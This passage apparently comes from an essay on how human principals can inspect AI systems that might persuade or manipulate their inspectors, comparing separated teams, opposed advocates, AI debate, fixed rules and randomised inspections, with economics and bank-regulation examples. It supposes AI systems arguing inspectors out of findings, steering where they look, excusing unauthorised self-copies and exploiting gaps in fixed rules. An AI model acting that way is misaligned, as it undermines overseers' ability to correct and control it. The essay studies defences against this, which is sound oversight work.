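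The system's argument may still reach the second team through the first. If the first team believes a false explanation, it may choose measurements that support that explanation or leave out those that seem unimportant. In Wang's experiment, many models gave more weight to a disinterested colleague than to the client. If human decision-makers do the same, an argument could be more convincing coming from a colleague than from the system. The form should therefore have space for facts that a third person could check, but not for the first team's opinion of the system.

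True explanations also get lost. Suppose a factory manager truthfully says that a padlocked door leads only to a storeroom. If the form asks only whether any doors are locked, the people deciding will fail a safe factory. They could send back written questions, but only if they suspected something was missing. A better form would ask where each door leads, but the principal would have to think of this in advance.

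Separation creates another inspection problem, because the people who decide now depend on people they can't fully observe. Separation makes most sense when the important facts are easy to measure and hard to describe misleadingly.

### Opposed advocates

A principal that wants to hear arguments can make sure it hears both sides. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that two people paid to promote opposite causes may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator when the principal can't see how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on the final decision.

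For example, suppose a clothing brand inspects a factory once a year, and will change that schedule only if it gets evidence that the factory needs more inspections or fewer. Each kind of evidence turns up half the time if somebody looks for it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the schedule stays the same.

If the brand pays a neutral investigator a bonus whenever it changes the schedule, she earns it half the time whether she looks for one kind of evidence or both, because a second search is as likely to cancel her first finding as to make up for finding nothing. She therefore has no reason to do the second search. If the brand instead hires one advocate for more inspections and another for fewer, and pays each only if her side wins, neither can win without searching. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time, so a bonus of more than four times the cost of a search is enough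 to make both search.

An AI system or its developer will usually already be arguing for approval, so the principal mainly needs an advocate against it. A human advocate might be badly outmatched, since the coached debaters could study their AI opponent for hours and still persuaded people less than it did. The principal could give both sides the same number of words, or use another AI system to argue against approval. Wachowiak and colleagues mention proposals in which two powerful AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

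Debate helps only if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. If the judge can't follow either side, she may choose the more fluent speaker. Advocates also have a reason to hide whatever hurts their side, so the principal may never see evidence that the opposing advocate misses. If the two AI systems share weaknesses, as several inspectors can, both may miss the same evidence.

### Fixed rules

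The strictest way to limit persuasion is to decide by a fixed rule. If a factory fails whenever a fire exit is found locked, no explanation can change the result. Tirole's argument about soft information also implies that when collusion makes an inspector's opinion worthless, the principal should base its decision on things it can verify.

The same question arises in bank regulation. According to Kwak (2012), supporters of simple rules say they are easier to monitor and harder to game, while supporters of complex rules say a complicated world needs them. Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech. The first Basel accord was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five risk classes, so a supervisor could work out a bank's required capital with pen and paper. The second accord was 347 pages long.

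Haldane and Madouros write mainly about uncertainty, not persuasion. A complex rule contains many numbers that somebody must estimate from past data, and when there is little data, the estimates can reflect chance patterns instead of real ones. In one study they cite, dividing money equally among all available assets did better than a sophisticated method unless that method had about 250 years of data. Complex rules may also lead people to concentrate on the small print to protect themselves. Many of the same features would help a persuader, who could argue about every estimated number.

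But a simple rule can still leave an inspector with discretion, and therefore open to persuasion. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that simple rules rely heavily on the judgement and experience of the people who use them. Paula Tkac, who interviewed Haldane at the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013), understood him to favour simple rules with "a fair amount of regulatory discretion".

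The inspected party can look for harmful actions that a fixed rule permits, and a superhuman system would probably find more of them than the people who wrote the rule. Haldane and Madouros note that banks exploited the bluntness of the first Basel accord. Someone must also be able to change a bad rule, so the inspected party can direct its arguments at that person instead, as banks did in the 1990s. A principal could require a long delay before any change takes effect. This would give others time to find flaws in the argument for the change, but it would also leave a bad rule in force for longer.

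### What inspectors' discretion is worth

A rule that removes all discretion also wastes what inspectors know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), by the economists who ran the Gujarat audit experiment, studies this problem. Working with an Indian environmental regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often.

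The extra inspections seem to have gone to the wrong plants. When the regulator could choose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. According to Duflo and colleagues' model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Their 2014 working paper estimates that an extra inspection cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

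The regulator achieved this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, which suggests that even rough judgement can be valuable when a few offenders cause most of the harm.

The study concerns discretion over where to look, which the principal can leave to the inspector while fixing the consequences of a finding. An inspector could choose which of an AI system's logs to examine but have no power to excuse an unauthorised copy she found. The system might still persuade her to look elsewhere, so the principal could assign some inspections at random. If it did so for one inspection in five and the three-to-one ratio held, it would lose about 13% of the benefit the inspections would bring if she chose them all.

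### What an unpersuadable inspector would miss

An inspector who ignores all arguments can't be misled by false ones, but she also learns nothing from true ones. Suppose nine in ten requests are safe. The principal gains 1 when a safe request is approved, loses 20 when a dangerous one is approved, and neither gains nor loses when a request is refused. The inspector approves a request if its argument convinces her. The table shows the principal's average gain per request for several hypothetical inspectors.

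| Inspector | Convinced by arguments for safe requests | Convinced by arguments for dangerous requests | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good judge of arguments | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Same judge, but half as easy to convince of anything | 40% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Same judge, with a good warden | 70% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Impossible to convince | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Facing a system that can argue for anything equally well | 80% | 80% | −0.88 |

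If the first inspector becomes half as easy to convince of everything, the gain halves, because she approves half as many safe requests as well as half as many dangerous ones. The warden helps because it reduces the effect of false arguments on her more than the effect of true ones. The last row is the only one where the principal does better with an inspector who ignores every argument. In that row, her approval gives no information about whether a request is safe, and the principal loses more from the dangerous requests than it gains from the safe ones.

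Wang raises the same concern about machine inspectors, citing research that found training a model not to give way can also make it worse at responding to new evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. A principal would like its inspectors to resist manipulation and remain open to persuasion, but an inspector who can't examine a reason can't tell which of the two she is facing.

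An inspector who can't follow an argument may still be able to test what it predicts. Suppose an AI system tells her that an odd pattern in its logs comes from a faulty clock, and offers a proof she can't follow. She can have someone replace the clock and see whether the pattern disappears. For this to work, the system must commit to a prediction before the test, and the inspectors must run the test on equipment it can't influence. Some claims can't be tested this way, especially claims about what a system would do in a situation that nobody can safely create.
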